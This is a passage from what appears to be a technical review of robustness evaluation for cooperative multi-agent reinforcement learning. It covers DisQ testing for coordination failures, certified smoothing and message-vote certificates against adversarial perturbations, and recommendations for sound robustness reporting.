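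The size of these gains is uncertain because the researchers chose the settings using the same scores they reported. This problem is especially severe for their recommendation to stop training early. The early-stopping procedure adds up clean performance, robustness and resilience at each evaluation and keeps the version of the team with the highest total. That version can't have a lower total than the final one, even if all the differences are noise. A fair test would choose the version using one set of perturbed episodes and score it on another.

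### Failures with no attacker

A team may also fail when nobody interferes with it. In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) search for starting positions from which the team does badly, without changing the agents' observations or actions.

Their method, DisQ, compares how much reward the agents expect. Agents that share a reward should roughly agree about how well an episode will go. For a starting state $s$, DisQ adds up the disagreements between all pairs of agents:

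$$D(s) = \sum_{i<j}\Big|\max_a Q_i(o_i,a) - \max_a Q_j(o_j,a)\Big|.$$

If one agent estimates a return of 100 and another estimates 20, the gap is 80. DisQ runs an episode only if the gap exceeds the 90th percentile of the gaps in 25 trial episodes. Calculating a gap takes one pass through each agent's network and no simulation, so DisQ can discard unpromising starts with little computation. The candidate starts come from either random sampling or a genetic algorithm that searches for low rewards.

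An episode counts as a failure if its reward is in the lowest 5% of rewards the same team gets from random starts. Random testing therefore has a failure rate of about 5% by definition, or somewhat more when many episodes have tied rewards. A failure is one of the team's worst episodes, but it may still be acceptable in practice. The table gives three of the results.

| Task | Choice of starts | Mean reward | Failure rate |
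|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker Listener, separate networks | Random | −48.1 | 5.0% |
| Speaker Listener, separate networks | Genetic with DisQ | −75.5 | 22.7% |
| Coin Collector, shared network | Random | 21.4 | 8.6% |
| Coin Collector, shared network | Genetic with DisQ | 27.6 | 25.0% |
| Simple Spread with three agents, shared network | Random | −127.9 | 5.0% |
| Simple Spread with three agents, shared network | Random with DisQ | −125.1 | 3.4% |

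In Speaker Listener, one agent tells another which landmark to approach. DisQ found 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes, while random testing needed 25,000 episodes to find 1,250. In Coin Collector, where two agents gather coins on a grid, the selected starts raised the average reward and nearly tripled the failure rate. They produced more very good episodes and more very bad ones, so the average alone would have made these starts look easier. The genetic algorithm without DisQ showed the same pattern more weakly, so the method of generating starts probably caused part of it.

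DisQ did not always help. In Simple Spread with three agents, which must cover landmarks without colliding, random testing with DisQ produced fewer failures than random testing alone. In a game where a knight and a wizard fight zombies, 85% of the shared-network team's failures had no large gap at any step. With separate networks in two-agent Simple Spread, most failures had one, but usually only after the episode had begun.

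A low reward also does not always mean poor coordination, since one agent may have played badly. In two-agent Simple Spread with separate networks, collisions occurred in 47.6% of failures and 21.7% of other episodes. With a shared network, the figures were 22.1% and 15.9%.

Gross and colleagues tested agents whose individual values estimate the return directly. In QMIX, the agents' values are only inputs to the mixing network and need not share a scale, so a gap between two agents' values may not mean that they disagree. Most of the StarCraft teams in this literature would therefore need a different signal. Searching over starting positions would still apply to them, because a win rate averages over starts just as a mean reward does.

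### Certificates: a floor under the score

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a decision or push the return below a stated value. Experiments with attackers cannot establish such a lower bound on robustness.

One technique, smoothing, comes from image recognition. The agent adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to its observation many times and takes the action that its policy chooses most often. Suppose the policy chooses this action with probability $p$ under the noise, where $p$ is above one half. Shifting the observation by $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, which can lower the probability to no less than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The action therefore keeps its majority as long as

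$$\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Mu and colleagues (2023) extended smoothing to teams in *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Agents can only estimate $p$ by sampling, so every certificate has a small chance of being wrong, and these chances add up. With eight agents and a 5% error rate for each, the probability of at least one false certificate can reach 40%. Mu and colleagues control the expected share of false certificates and account for each agent's importance to the team. They then use a tree search to turn guarantees about actions into a lower bound on the team's reward. They tested VDN and QMIX teams of two and four agents.

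The budget here is the Euclidean size of the change to observations, $\|\delta\|_2$, so the guarantee is weak against attackers who may alter every entry slightly. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $p = 0.9$, the certified distance is 0.128. Changing each of the 80 entries in an 8m observation by $\varepsilon$ moves it a distance of $\varepsilon\sqrt{80}$, so the certificate covers an $\varepsilon$ of only 0.014. The attacks on StarCraft teams described earlier used 0.1. Certifying $\varepsilon = 0.1$ with $p = 0.99$ would take noise with a standard deviation of about 0.38, and a team might play poorly with observations that noisy.

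Guaranteeing a minimum return is even harder, because the number of possible action sequences grows so quickly. If an attacker could switch each of two agents between two actions at every step, a 30-step battle would have about $10^{18}$ possible sequences of joint actions. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed team, and it doesn't protect against forced actions, which bypass the observation.

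*Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Multi-Agent Communication* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) gives a different kind of certificate, for attacks on messages. Its defence, AME, combines decisions based on random subsets of messages. The budget is the number of messages the attacker can corrupt, and the attacker may rewrite those messages completely.

The guarantee comes from counting how many votes corrupt messages can affect. If an agent receives eight messages and makes a provisional decision from each of the 28 possible pairs, two corrupt messages contaminate 13 pairs and leave 15 clean. Any action with at least 14 votes must then have at least one vote from a clean pair. Three corrupt messages contaminate 18 pairs, so an action needs 19 votes and a simple majority is no longer enough. Using single messages instead of pairs would restore the guarantee for three corrupt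 messages, but each provisional decision would be based on less information.

The vote count proves only that the agent takes an action it might have chosen from honest messages alone. A pair of honest messages can still lack the one that mattered, and corrupt votes may decide which of several supported actions wins. The guaranteed minimum return is therefore the worst that such choices can produce over a whole episode, which may be far below the return without an attack.

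### What a sound report contains

A useful report gives the clean score first, then scores over a range of budgets, including some larger than the training budget. A single budget can mislead, as RAP's vanishing lead over RARL on 2s3z showed. The report should state the budget's unit and whether it applies per step, per episode or to the whole of training. It should also give the average number of actions the attacker actually forced, because an attacker allowed eight may usually force only five.

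A paper that reports a robustness score should state whether the attacker knows the global state, the agents' networks, their observations or only their past behaviour. It should also state which team the attacker trained against, for how long, and how the researchers chose the attacker whose score they report. At least one attacker should have trained from scratch against the finished team.

Papers should state what their "±" over seeds represents. With five runs, a standard deviation of 5 points corresponds to a 95% confidence interval for the mean of about ±6.2, so "±5" can mean different things in different papers. Papers should also separate the variation between training runs of the team from the variation between training runs of the attacker. Averaging over attackers hides the effect of the strongest one, so a paper should report both the mean and the lowest score for each trained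 team, with the lowest score checked on new episodes.
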